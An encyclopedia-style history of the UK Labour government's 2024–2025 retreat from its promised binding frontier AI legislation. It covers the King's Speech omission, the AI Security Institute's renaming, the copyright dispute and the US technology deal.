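# The UK Labour government's retreat from binding frontier AI legislation, 2024 to 2025

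## The 2024 pledge and the first King's Speech

The Labour Party won the UK general election of 4 July 2024 on a manifesto that promised to regulate frontier AI by law. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Binding regulation would replace those companies' voluntary promises with duties that the state can enforce. Labour planned more than one version of an AI bill but had published none by the end of 2025. The government first omitted the bill from the King's Speech, which set out its programme for Parliament less than two weeks after the election.

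### What Labour inherited

Britain had no general AI statute in 2024. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had chosen to have existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection, govern the use of AI in their own fields. Nobody would owe general duties merely for building a model. A March 2023 policy paper gave the regulators five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability, but did not make them law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AI policy, defended the approach again in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The reasoning was that risk depends on where and how people use a system, so the regulator who knows the setting should judge it.

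In the same document, DSIT acknowledges where this approach fails. No single regulator's remit fully covers a general-purpose model, and one flaw in such a model can cause harm in hospitals and in recruitment at once. DSIT gives the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool, which discriminates because of the foreign-built model underneath it. A rejected candidate can bring a claim against the firm, but equality law is hard to apply to the company that built the model.

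The Conservatives relied on voluntary commitments from those companies. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, ministers asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. At the summit, leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before and after release. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, would do the testing. Sunak's government had just set it up as the first body of its kind, and TIME put its funding at ten times that of its American counterpart. AISI had expertise but no powers. DSIT wrote that it "is not a regulator" and would not certify any model as safe, because it was unclear whether the available techniques could support such a judgment. If AISI's testers found a dangerous capability, they would raise it with the developer and the officials who managed AI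 risk.

DSIT did not expect this arrangement to be permanent. It wrote, "Some mandatory measures will ultimately be required across all jurisdictions", and set conditions for legislating. Ministers would have to doubt that all relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, find that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and be confident that a law would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. A government could delay legislation for years by judging the last condition unmet. The two parties were nonetheless closer than their rhetoric suggested. Both accepted that binding duties would come and should fall on a small number of developers, but they disagreed about when. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reported persistent rumours that the Conservatives had been working on a law to make the voluntary safety assessments compulsory.

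### How Labour built the pledge

Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, made the first version of the promise on 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit closed. After Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate", Kyle responded that Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation" of the small group of companies building the most powerful models, according to the Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology*. Companies would have to tell the government before training a model above a certain level of capability, carry out safety tests under independent oversight, and maintain tough information security. DSIT's guidance from the same autumn, which gives an idea of what such security involves, covered protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

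In February 2024 Kyle shifted the emphasis to information sharing. "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," he told the BBC, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. Developers would have to hand over all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* reported that the plan still included the duties on training thresholds and independent oversight, and said that as a whole it went "significantly further" than the Bletchley agreement.

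Later that month Kyle pressed the point in the Commons. He claimed that the government's own paper accepted that every jurisdiction would need mandatory reporting of frontier AI, and asked why the minister was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). This slightly overstated the paper. DSIT had referred to "mandatory measures" in general and had qualified them with the word "ultimately", and the parties disagreed about when such measures should be introduced.

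By June, before Labour took office, Kyle had settled on a more modest aim than the one he announced in November, which was to write existing promises into law. *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*, by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, quotes his remarks at the London Tech Week conference, where he said Labour would require frontier companies to release their safety data in order to legislate "the standards that are already in the voluntary code". He also ruled out anything as stringent as the European Union's AI Act, saying it might deter investment. The newsletter Transformer also reported a promise to put AISI on "a statutory footing", meaning a basis in an Act of Parliament.

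Labour's manifesto, published on 13 June 2024, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence, which Computer Weekly printed in full, also promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. It kept the target and the word "binding" from Kyle's speeches but omitted the duties, with no mention of training thresholds, independent oversight, information security, test data or AISI. Manifestos are normally brief, but the lack of detail meant that ministers could later keep the promise with almost any enforceable rule on frontier companies. Voters who wanted compulsory testing had only Kyle's interviews to hold them to.

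### What a law would have added

Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks and refuses AISI's request for access, saying it has no time. Under the voluntary commitments, AISI can object and ministers can complain in public, but the company has broken no law. A statutory duty would make the refusal a breach that the state could penalise. It would also cover new companies that never signed the commitments, and no company could withdraw from it after a change of management. DSIT had itself warned that commercial incentives might not always match the public good while companies raced to release stronger models, and that voluntary governance would become much harder if more firms joined the race.

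How much a law would add depends on what it requires companies to do, though. In 2024, Kyle mostly described disclosure requirements. Under these, a company could hand over alarming test results and still release the model, unless the law also gave somebody the power to stop it. Kyle's published remarks from this period do not propose such a power.

Labour also had not settled which companies it meant, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) on the day the manifesto came out. A CNBC report, which NBC Chicago ran as *Britain's Labour faces an uphill battle*, suggested OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral. That list was a journalist's, and whether the smaller companies belonged on it would depend on the threshold.

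Setting the threshold was the hardest technical problem. Kyle wanted companies to report before training a model above a given capability, but developers do not always know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. The reporting duty would therefore need a proxy that companies could measure or forecast beforehand. DSIT had suggested combining the computing power used in training with tests of ability in risky areas, and adjusting the thresholds as the technology changed.

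Labour did not say who would enforce its proposed rules or what the penalties would be. A statutory footing would secure AISI's existence without making it an inspectorate, and companies that had welcomed its staff as partners might treat them differently once they could impose fines. DSIT's February 2024 paper had raised most of these questions, including what threshold to set, how to enforce the rules, whether to change civil or criminal liability, and whether the law needed to reach companies abroad. Labour went into the election without answering them publicly.

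DSIT had made a respectable case for waiting, arguing that binding measures introduced too early could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. Kirsty Innes of Labour Together, a think tank close to the party, argued for moving faster, citing the Online Safety Act, which took six years to get from first proposal to law while the internet changed around it. "You've got to be much quicker about it now," she told TIME. Her example also supports DSIT's caution, because if statutes take that long, a government that wants one should start early but be wary of writing today's technology into it.

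### 17 July 2024

A manifesto has no legal force. To turn a promise into law, ministers must settle the policy, often after a public consultation, then have lawyers draft a bill and take it through both Houses of Parliament. The King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads, opens each parliamentary session and lists the bills the government plans for it. A place on the list matters because parliamentary time is short and the government controls most of it. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes had taken his own AI bill through the House of Lords by May 2024, but a bill without government backing rarely gets much further. The government can still introduce bills that are not on the list, and the speech customarily ends with a notice that other measures will follow.

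Many people expected an AI bill in Labour's first King's Speech. The day before the speech, UKTN's *AI bill expected in Starmer's first King's Speech in shift from Sunak* (2024) cited a Financial Times report that one was coming and would focus on large language models. The Cabinet Office declined to comment. The trade body techUK wrote in *The first King's Speech of the new Government sets economic growth* that it had also expected a narrow bill on frontier models.

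The King read out a single sentence on AI legislation, saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. In 2026, after another King's Speech without an AI bill, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called that wording "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto. That seems right, but the word "seek" alone proves little, since the King also said the government would "seek to strengthen the border", and a border bill followed.

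The layout of *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), from the Prime Minister's Office, is better evidence of the government's plans. The official text prints the names of planned bills in brackets after the promises they are meant to fulfil. The Employment Rights Bill appears this way in the sentence just before the one on AI, but the sentence on AI has no bill after it. The briefing notes list forty pieces of legislation, including one to extend an existing law on women bishops in the House of Lords, but none on AI. Four of the forty are drafts, which a government publishes for comment when it is not ready to legislate, and ministers did not propose even a draft bill for AI. Allnutt, Given and colleagues (2024) counted two mentions of artificial intelligence in the 104 pages of notes, neither of which points to a bill.

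The government remained committed to legislation, but spokesmen for Downing Street and DSIT then confirmed to TechCrunch that there was no plan for an AI bill yet. DSIT told CNBC that it would "consult on the details" before drafting legislation. *King's Speech* (Davies, 2024), citing the Financial Times, added that the consultation had no timetable.

Harbottle & Lewis wondered whether "appropriate legislation" might mean a separate bill or new powers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was on the list. In October 2026, ministers did table a clause to that bill that would give them powers over AI companies, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

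The evidence that a finished AI bill was taken out of the speech is thin. Nover wrote in *From Sunak to Starmer* that the government pulled the bill at the last minute "for undisclosed reasons", but gave no source. The policy analyst Monica Horten (2024) wrote in *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?* that it had disappeared without warning. However, Transformer had noted on 5 July that Politico thought a bill unlikely to be in the first King's Speech, although it also reported that DSIT officials had begun drafting one. If Politico was right, there may have been only an early draft, and an over-confident press story may have suggested otherwise. A late change of mind is still possible, and the official documents are consistent with either account.

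The explanations offered that month were guesses too. An unnamed technology executive told the Financial Times of a "suspicion" that ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative". Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, pointed to limits on how many bills each department may bring in a session, and thought AI was a lower priority. DSIT did get two other bills, which fits that view but does not prove it. Horten suggested that ministers had simply found the subject complicated. The lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond suggested in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that a new government with much else to do had not yet worked out the detail. This explanation needs the fewest assumptions, because the government had been in office for only twelve days and the pledge did have gaps, but it would explain a delay of months better than one of years.

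Reactions were divided. In *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (Coulter, 2024), the investor Nathan Benaich said AI companies would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, welcomed the sentence as confirmation that the government would legislate "in this Parliament" and urged it to introduce a bill as soon as practicable (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). A Parliament can last five years, so even on this favourable reading ministers had plenty of time.

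Donald Trump's return to the presidency played no part in this, since he won re-election on 5 November 2024, sixteen weeks after the speech. Joe Biden was still president in July, and in February Kyle had cited the United States as a country that already made frontier companies report to the government, and said Britain ought to catch up.

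## The short safety bill, July 2024 to March 2025

On 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech, technology secretary Peter Kyle set out the proposed law in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024). It would apply to the few developers of the most powerful models and create no new rules for people who only use AI. It would also put AISI on a statutory footing and concentrate on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". Kyle said a consultation would follow "shortly".

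The law was the statement's second subject, as the title suggests. Kyle mainly wanted to announce that Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, would write a plan for expanding Britain's AI industry and the use of AI in public services. Clifford's plan came out in January 2025, but the government had not published the consultation by the end of March.

The government never published the short bill, even in draft. The only evidence of its contents is what ministers said and what unnamed people told journalists.

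### What the bill would have done

In the summer of 2024 Kyle assured technology companies that the bill would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everyone with a cause adds a clause. Computing reported that it would cover only the most advanced models. TipRanks' *UK's AI bill will be narrowly focused on most advanced models*, summarising the Financial Times, said the bill had two purposes, to deal with the companies' existing voluntary agreements and to turn AISI into a government body in its own right. The Financial Times' sources expected the bill before the end of the year.

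Kyle confirmed both purposes on 5 November 2024 at a House of Lords Science and Technology Committee hearing, published as *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). The first part of the law would turn the voluntary commitments into legal duties, so that "there will be a compulsion for pre-release of the models for testing". The second would make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

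He put it more cautiously on 3 December, in evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He said of what he called the voluntary code, "I am merely putting it on to a statutory footing," and told any companies listening that he would not change their existing level of regulation. Yet in the same answer he said that nobody could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code. The two positions are consistent if the companies were already keeping their promises, because a law would then affect only a company that stopped.

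Outsiders could not check whether they were. The Commons committee had asked the government to name any models that AISI had been unable to examine. Ministers replied in January 2025 that many of the details were commercially sensitive, as the lawyer Tom Whittaker recounts in *Governance of AI*.

After the December hearing, Kyle asked the committee to change "the voluntary code" to "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". The correction reflected a real difficulty, because there was no single code to enact. Companies had made one set of undertakings at Bletchley and another at the Seoul summit in May 2024. At Seoul they promised to say in advance what level of risk they would treat as intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below it. A minister had told the Lords on 21 November that the law would build on both summits, according to Parallel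 Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). Enacting the Seoul promise would have made it unlawful to sell some models, whereas a duty to allow testing would not by itself have kept any off the market.

Kyle's answers point to the weaker version. Lord Strasburger, a member of the Lords committee, asked whether AISI would have the "teeth" to step in when it found something unsafe. Kyle replied that the dangers were serious, that he was putting AISI on a statutory footing and that countries had to work together, but he proposed no power to stop a release. When the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked in December who would monitor models once they were in use, he left that to existing regulators.

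It was also unsettled which companies the bill should cover. Kyle told the Lords that the American frontier companies and Google DeepMind had all signed the commitments. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that rivalled some of those companies' models. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs the next month that DeepSeek had shown there would be "more than a handful of companies" building large language models. He meant this as good news about competition, but it complicated plans for a bill aimed at a handful of companies.

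Kyle had a clearer plan for AISI. He wanted its objectives set in statute so that no minister could interfere with it, "including me". Ten weeks later he renamed it and announced what it would and would not work on.

### A consultation that kept receding

Kyle gave neither committee a date. He told the Lords that he "will be introducing legislation" and was acting "swiftly" on AISI, and told the Commons that "the time has come". Tech Monitor reported that he gave a timetable at a Financial Times conference in the week of the Lords hearing, saying the government would legislate in the following year and present the bill within the current parliamentary session. The date the newspaper's sources had given in the summer had therefore already slipped.

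By his own account, he moved faster on cybersecurity. He told the Lords committee that he received a classified briefing on it on his first day in office and asked for an extra bill within a couple of days. That bill went into the King's Speech.

The government made its next promise on 10 January 2025, in its reply to a report on AI governance that the Commons committee had published before the election. Ministers agreed that Britain needed a law specific to AI. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* quotes their promise of "highly targeted" legislation with "binding requirements" on a handful of companies. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that the consultation would appear "shortly", the same word Kyle had used in July.

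Two details of the reply suggest that the policy was not yet firm. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the consultation would cover how the law should identify the most powerful models, so ministers had not settled the threshold after six months in office. A statutory footing would also now strengthen AISI's role in "leading voluntary collaboration" with developers. That does not rule out compulsory testing, since an institute can do both, but it is weaker than the "compulsion" of November.

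### Clifford's plan, Paris and AISI's new name

Three days after that reply, Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* appeared, with fifty recommendations. The government accepted nearly all of them in a response with the same title, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Keir Starmer, the Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation". Ministers promised to expand the state's AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, to create zones where data centres would get power and planning permission more easily, and to set up a unit to back British "national champions".

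Clifford recommended that Britain keep relying on sector regulators and regarded the flexibility of this approach as a strength, according to Clifford Chance's *Unpacking the UK AI Action Plan* (2025). His first guiding principle, as listed in Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, was that Britain should be on the side of innovators in everything it does. Ministers agreed to his proposal that every regulator report each year on how it had enabled AI innovation, but they did not ask for a matching report on harms prevented.

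The government still planned the short bill when it answered recommendation 23, in which Clifford had asked only for continued support for AISI and its research. Ministers replied that they would also consult on a law and establish AISI as a statutory body. They gave the law two aims, listing "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" ahead of protection from the critical risks of the next generation of models. The timetable beside this answer reads "Spring 2025". The date may not apply only to the consultation, because the same entry covers AISI's funding, but Whittaker took it as the consultation date. Another law firm, BCLP (2025), complained that the government had said nothing further about its planned regime.

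Kyle had already argued in July 2024 that the safety law would help growth by "ending regulatory uncertainty", so it would be too simple to say that growth displaced safety in January. By then, though, the growth plan had fifty recommendations, delivery dates and a unit in DSIT to follow them up, while the safety law was mentioned in part of one table entry.

Donald Trump took office a week later and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) described the new administration's approach as "comparatively brakes-off" and asked whether Britain and the European Union could lead on safety instead. On 11 February the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" at the Paris summit, the third in the international series that began at Bletchley. Britain and the United States then declined to sign a declaration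 on inclusive and sustainable AI that about sixty countries, including China, had accepted.

The British government said it refused the declaration because the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It denied trying to please Washington. The declaration had no legal force, so refusing it did not directly affect the short bill. Taken at face value, the objection suggests that the government was still concerned about dangerous models. But it did not produce its own bill, where it could have offered the firmer wording on security that it wanted.

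On 14 February, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee. He wrote that the name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said DSIT was addressing by other means. He had instructed it to lead in testing models "wherever they come from", and had created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

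The word "safety" had been dropped, but most of the subject remained. Kyle also wrote that models might become dangerous even if nobody misused them, and that Britain could not ignore this. He did not mention the bill, AISI's independence or any duty on companies to submit to the tests.

### "There is no Bill at the moment"

In a written statement on 3 February 2025, two weeks after Trump's inauguration, Kyle (2025) repeated the commitment to legislate for binding requirements that would build on the Seoul promises. A week later the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose complained that Labour had promised a bill in opposition and in government but "continues to say very little about what it will do". He added that the uncertainty was hurting AI companies, their customers and copyright holders (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Vallance answered that the government was "continuing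 to refine the proposals" and would engage extensively "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), a phrase that in Westminster usage commits a minister to nothing.

Vallance went further the next day before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Work of the Science Minister* (2025). Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, asked how the bill was progressing and whether it would strengthen pre-release testing. Vallance said the government would bring it forward and consult, but could not give a timetable. He did not confirm that testing would be compulsory, saying instead that it was important that the big companies "want to work with" AISI. Pearce then asked whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order had affected the drafting. "There is no Bill at the moment," Vallance replied, only "a series of discussions around what it might look like".

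That did not answer the question about Trump. Vallance came closer when he was then asked about Europe. He said it was "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with rules entirely its own, and that Britain was looking for ways to harmonise with both the EU and the United States. A minister could hold that view under any president, but in February 2025 it was hard to see how Britain could pass a binding law on frontier models and still harmonise with Washington.

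The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), published on 24 February, has shaped most accounts since. It reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas and now did not expect to do so before the summer, because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. One source said there were "no hard proposals" for the legislation. Another said that officials had prepared a version months earlier, and that Trump's return had put it in doubt because ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

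The two accounts may contradict each other less than they seem to. Officials can draft clauses long before ministers agree on a policy, and someone who had seen the clauses would describe the position differently from someone waiting for the policy. Transformer had reported in July 2024 that drafting was under way. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also described the government as drafting a bill, although it relied on press reports for what the bill would do. If a draft existed, Vallance's "no Bill" was true only in the sense that the government had adopted none. Nobody has published a document that would show whether a draft existed.

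After Kyle's November remarks, Onwurah had believed that the bill was "coming soon", but she now worried that it was not. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reproduced comments in which she said her committee had asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. The government replied that it remained committed to legislating, was still refining its proposals and would consult in due course. This repeated Vallance's answer of 10 February almost word for word, and neither reply addressed her question.

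### The explanations and the dates

The case for American influence rests mainly on the Guardian's sources. Other publications soon repeated it, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. TechRepublic and Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) both credited the Guardian. The Lewis Silkin article told clients on 6 March to expect the bill in the summer "if at all". Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* went further, stating that fear of an American backlash had "repeatedly" delayed the bill.

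The dates do not support "repeatedly". By the week of the US election, more than three months had passed since Kyle promised a consultation "shortly", and he was talking of legislation in the following year, so Trump's victory caused neither delay. Ministers may have been hedging against it beforehand, but no source says so. After the vote they restated the plan in November, December and January, and again after the inauguration.

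American influence fits February much better. Within a month the stated timing changed from "Spring 2025" to "in due course", and the main event in between was the change of government in Washington. The repeal of Biden's order also removed an argument for the bill. A year earlier Kyle had presented compulsory reporting as catching up with the United States, but now a British law would have put duties on American companies that their own government had just lifted. This makes the Guardian's account plausible but does not confirm it, and it remains unclear whether anyone in Washington asked for the delay or ministers guessed it would be welcome there.

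Fear of losing investment is harder to test because it was there all along, so it cannot by itself explain why the timetable slipped when it did. It shows in Kyle's promise to avoid a Christmas tree bill and in his aside to the companies in December. He told both committees with some pride that an investment summit in October 2024 had brought in £24.3 billion of commitments related to AI, and he told the Commons that burdensome regulation was driving innovators away. But the government also argued that a narrow law would *help* investment by ending uncertainty, and Camrose thought the delay was doing the damage. If the bill had only written existing promises into law, companies already keeping them would have had little reason to leave.

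From February, this fear is hard to separate from the American explanation. The Guardian's second source said Trump mattered because of investment, and the companies ministers hoped to attract were largely American.

The remaining possibility is that the government had no agreed proposal to publish, which best explains the months before the American election. In January ministers were still planning to ask how to identify the models, and in February Vallance was still asking what the appropriate regulation would be. But Kyle had confidently described the bill's two parts for months, and a consultation does not need finished clauses. The department could have put the open questions to the public in the autumn of 2024, so indecision over detail is not enough to explain the silence. Either ministers disagreed about something larger, or the bill was never urgent enough for anyone to force the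 decisions, but the public record does not show which.

The government did not open a consultation in the spring. On 29 April Vallance told the Lords to expect it "later this year" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also said the law would deal with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people at most intellectual work, and with the superintelligence that might follow. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this as a sign that ministers were reserving the bill for more advanced systems than people had expected. Kyle's July phrase about the systems of tomorrow had allowed for this, but in November he had talked about the companies that had already signed up and the models they were about to release.

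## The comprehensive bill under Kyle and Kendall, 2025

In June 2025 Kyle replaced the short bill with plans for a comprehensive one covering both AI safety and copyright. Tech Monitor, summarising a Guardian report that quoted him, wrote that he would introduce it in the next parliamentary session. The bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which the Guardian's sources thought might come in May 2026, so any law was at least a year away.

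The previous summer, Kyle had assured technology companies that he would not let others add their causes to the bill. He was now adding a very contentious one himself because of a dispute over a different bill.

### The copyright dispute

AI companies train their models on text, music and pictures, much of it under copyright. In a consultation the previous winter, ministers had said they would prefer to let companies use such work unless its owner opted out. Writers and musicians objected, and their allies in the House of Lords took up the cause during debates on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about improving the use of data in public services and the economy. Beeban Kidron, an independent peer, led attempts to make AI developers tell copyright owners which works they had used and how they had obtained them.

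The Commons had already removed similar amendments twice when Kyle asked MPs to reject another on 22 May 2025. He argued that the data bill "was never intended to be about" AI or copyright, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), and promised "a comprehensive set of legislative measures" instead. He said he regretted naming a preferred option before creators felt he had listened to them, and accepted that the opt-out would not bring the two sides together. Working groups from both industries would look for an approach that both could accept.

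Polly Billington, a Labour MP, suggested a quicker course: putting reserve powers into the data bill that ministers could use if AI companies kept breaking the rules. Kyle replied that his successors might use such open-ended powers in vastly different ways, and that Parliament should settle the rules itself. This was a reasonable constitutional objection, but it left creators waiting for a full bill with no date. When another Labour MP asked him for one, he said the legislative programme was in the hands of the King and the Leader of the House.

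The two Houses agreed the data bill on 11 June. The Commons had rejected Kidron's amendments, but the government now had to produce an economic impact assessment within nine months of the Act's passing (Hogan Lovells, 2025), along with a report on copyright and AI. Peers had secured these deadlines but no new duties on AI companies. The copyright proposals did not become law through the promised AI bill in 2026 because that year's King's Speech did not include one.

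### Was the wider bill a more serious plan?

There was a practical case for a comprehensive bill. Peers had attached copyright clauses to a bill about data, so they would almost certainly have tried the same with a bill about AI. A short safety bill introduced in the summer of 2025 might soon have grown, and if ministers had to settle copyright anyway, they could reasonably prefer to do it on their own terms. Copyright also had determined supporters in both Houses, including many Labour MPs, whose interest in the bill might have helped the less popular safety clauses pass.

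But the safety clauses would also have to wait for the copyright ones. Kyle said the short bill would mostly have held a few companies to promises they had already made. Copyright was a dispute about money between two industries the government wanted to grow, and Kyle told MPs that no law would get through either House until he could answer their objections. The report on copyright was not due until March 2026, perhaps two months before the King's Speech, which left little time to turn its conclusions into a bill.

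On 10 June, an MP defending the government's position told the Commons that copyright needed "a proper process" and a "comprehensive picture". As an example, he recalled that an earlier Labour government had published a white paper before passing the Digital Economy Act 2010. But he conceded that most of that Act was so controversial that it never took effect, which makes the example a discouraging one. Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings, carries the debate.

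Ministers said little about the new bill's contents. When the Conservative John Whittingdale asked on 25 June when they would bring forward proposals on AI, the minister Chris Bryant answered, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them" (Westminster Brief). On 21 July, a year after Kyle had promised a consultation "shortly", a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing one on a bill "that would go across" AI generally. He said it would be very wrong to rush.

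In the same exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer raised an apparent breach of the voluntary commitments. He said Google had agreed not to release frontier models without a document explaining who had tested them and how, but had released Gemini 2.5 in March without one. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting safety testing into law. The minister agreed that safety was very important and described AISI's work with companies, but did not say whether the bill would make testing compulsory.

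On this evidence, the comprehensive bill was a less serious plan than the short bill. Kyle had named the short bill's main parts, compulsory testing and an independent AISI, but no minister in these exchanges named a duty that the comprehensive bill would place on a frontier developer.

### Kendall's arrival and the agreement with Washington

In early September Starmer moved Kyle to the business department and replaced him at DSIT with Liz Kendall, previously the work and pensions secretary. Kanishka Narayan joined her as a junior minister on 7 September, according to UK Parliament. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* described the period before her appointment as "a year of drift", in which the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation.

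On 18 September, during Donald Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* commits both countries to work on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to promote exports of each other's chips, data centres and models.

The memorandum did not legally prevent Britain from regulating frontier AI. It creates no binding obligations, leaves cooperation subject to national law and allows either government to withdraw. It does not define "pro-innovation", and Kyle had presented even the short bill as good for growth. But it did create political pressure, because it would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a broader trade agreement. A British law that angered the US government could therefore have put that agreement at risk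 as well as joint research.

In May, a peer asked what a technology partnership with the United States would mean for AI regulation in Britain, and the government said it would be "inappropriate to comment" on future discussions (Parallel Parliament). Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* reports that, after the two countries signed the deal, Kendall told the BBC that AI companies had received no guarantees on copyright. Ministers do not appear to have given the same assurance about safety law.

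Sarah Cameron, a lawyer at the firm, saw a difference between the memorandum and Britain's own AI plan, which had combined innovation with regulation and public protection. She also pointed out that Britain had so far resisted American pressure to drop its digital services tax, so it was not simply doing what Washington wanted.

The agreement did give AISI a clearer role. Its partnership with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would cover testing standards, research on the most advanced models and staff exchanges, none of which required an Act of Parliament. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" that partnership.

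The agreement came too late to explain the delay announced in June. Talks were under way by May and may have influenced ministers, but no public evidence links them to the bill.

### From "a consultation" to "any consultations"

In July the government was "preparing a consultation on AI legislation", but on 17 November a minister told the Lords that she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill". She said she would keep Parliament informed about "any consultations ahead of bringing forward any legislation" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). The peer who had asked the question said Labour had adopted the Conservatives' policy of "wait and see", and called for a bill covering every sector "right now". The minister replied that existing regulators already governed AI. Chris Holmes's private member's bill on AI of 2024 had lapsed when Parliament dissolved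 for the election.

A second peer asked whether it would be extraordinary to hold months of talks on copyright and then produce no bill. The minister replied that it was "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until those talks ended. This is the clearest official statement that copyright was delaying legislation. Given the question, she may have meant only legislation on copyright. But if ministers still intended to cover copyright and AI safety in one bill, the safety provisions had to wait as well.

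Kendall gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December, almost a year after Kyle had told it that "the time has come". The committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025) records 83 questions, on subjects from drug prices to digital identity. Kendall named growth as her first priority, then public services, then children's online safety and skills. When the chair, Chi Onwurah, asked where her vision differed from Kyle's, Kendall said the two were "completely in alignment", except that as a woman and a feminist she wanted to see more women in technology.

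That answer is weak evidence about the bill, because neither of them had mentioned it. Her claim is fair on growth, which Kyle had also put first. But he had used his appearance a year earlier to argue for a law on frontier AI, and she did not include one among her priorities.

The bill came up only at question 81, after Kendall had agreed to stay an extra ten minutes. They had been discussing the market in "assurance", meaning firms that check whether AI products work as they should. Onwurah asked for a yes or no on whether an AI bill would come first. Kendall said she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act", such as growth and protecting children, rather than "a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah replied that this sounded like a no.

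Accounts of this answer soon differed. Hersey (2025) wrote the same day, in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, that Kendall did not expect an overarching bill in the next session, which would begin in mid-2026. Two days later he wrote, in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, that she had "effectively dismissed" one for the foreseeable future. The Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer told MPs on 10 December that she had suggested there would be no general AI law in this Parliament, which could last until 2029. Onwurah said in the same debate that Kendall would legislate where needed but "did not commit to an AI Bill".

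Onwurah's version is closest to the transcript. Kendall did not mention the next session or the rest of the Parliament, or say that the government had abandoned its manifesto promise. Ministers had not introduced the bill and did not formally cancel it. But Kendall had an easy chance to say that a general bill was still coming, and she described a different approach instead.

Narayan was equally noncommittal in that debate, held in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on legislation. The former Labour minister Anneliese Dodds asked when the bill would come and whether it would require testing of frontier models before release. Narayan replied that the government did "not speculate on legislation" and would keep Parliament updated on "any consultation" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

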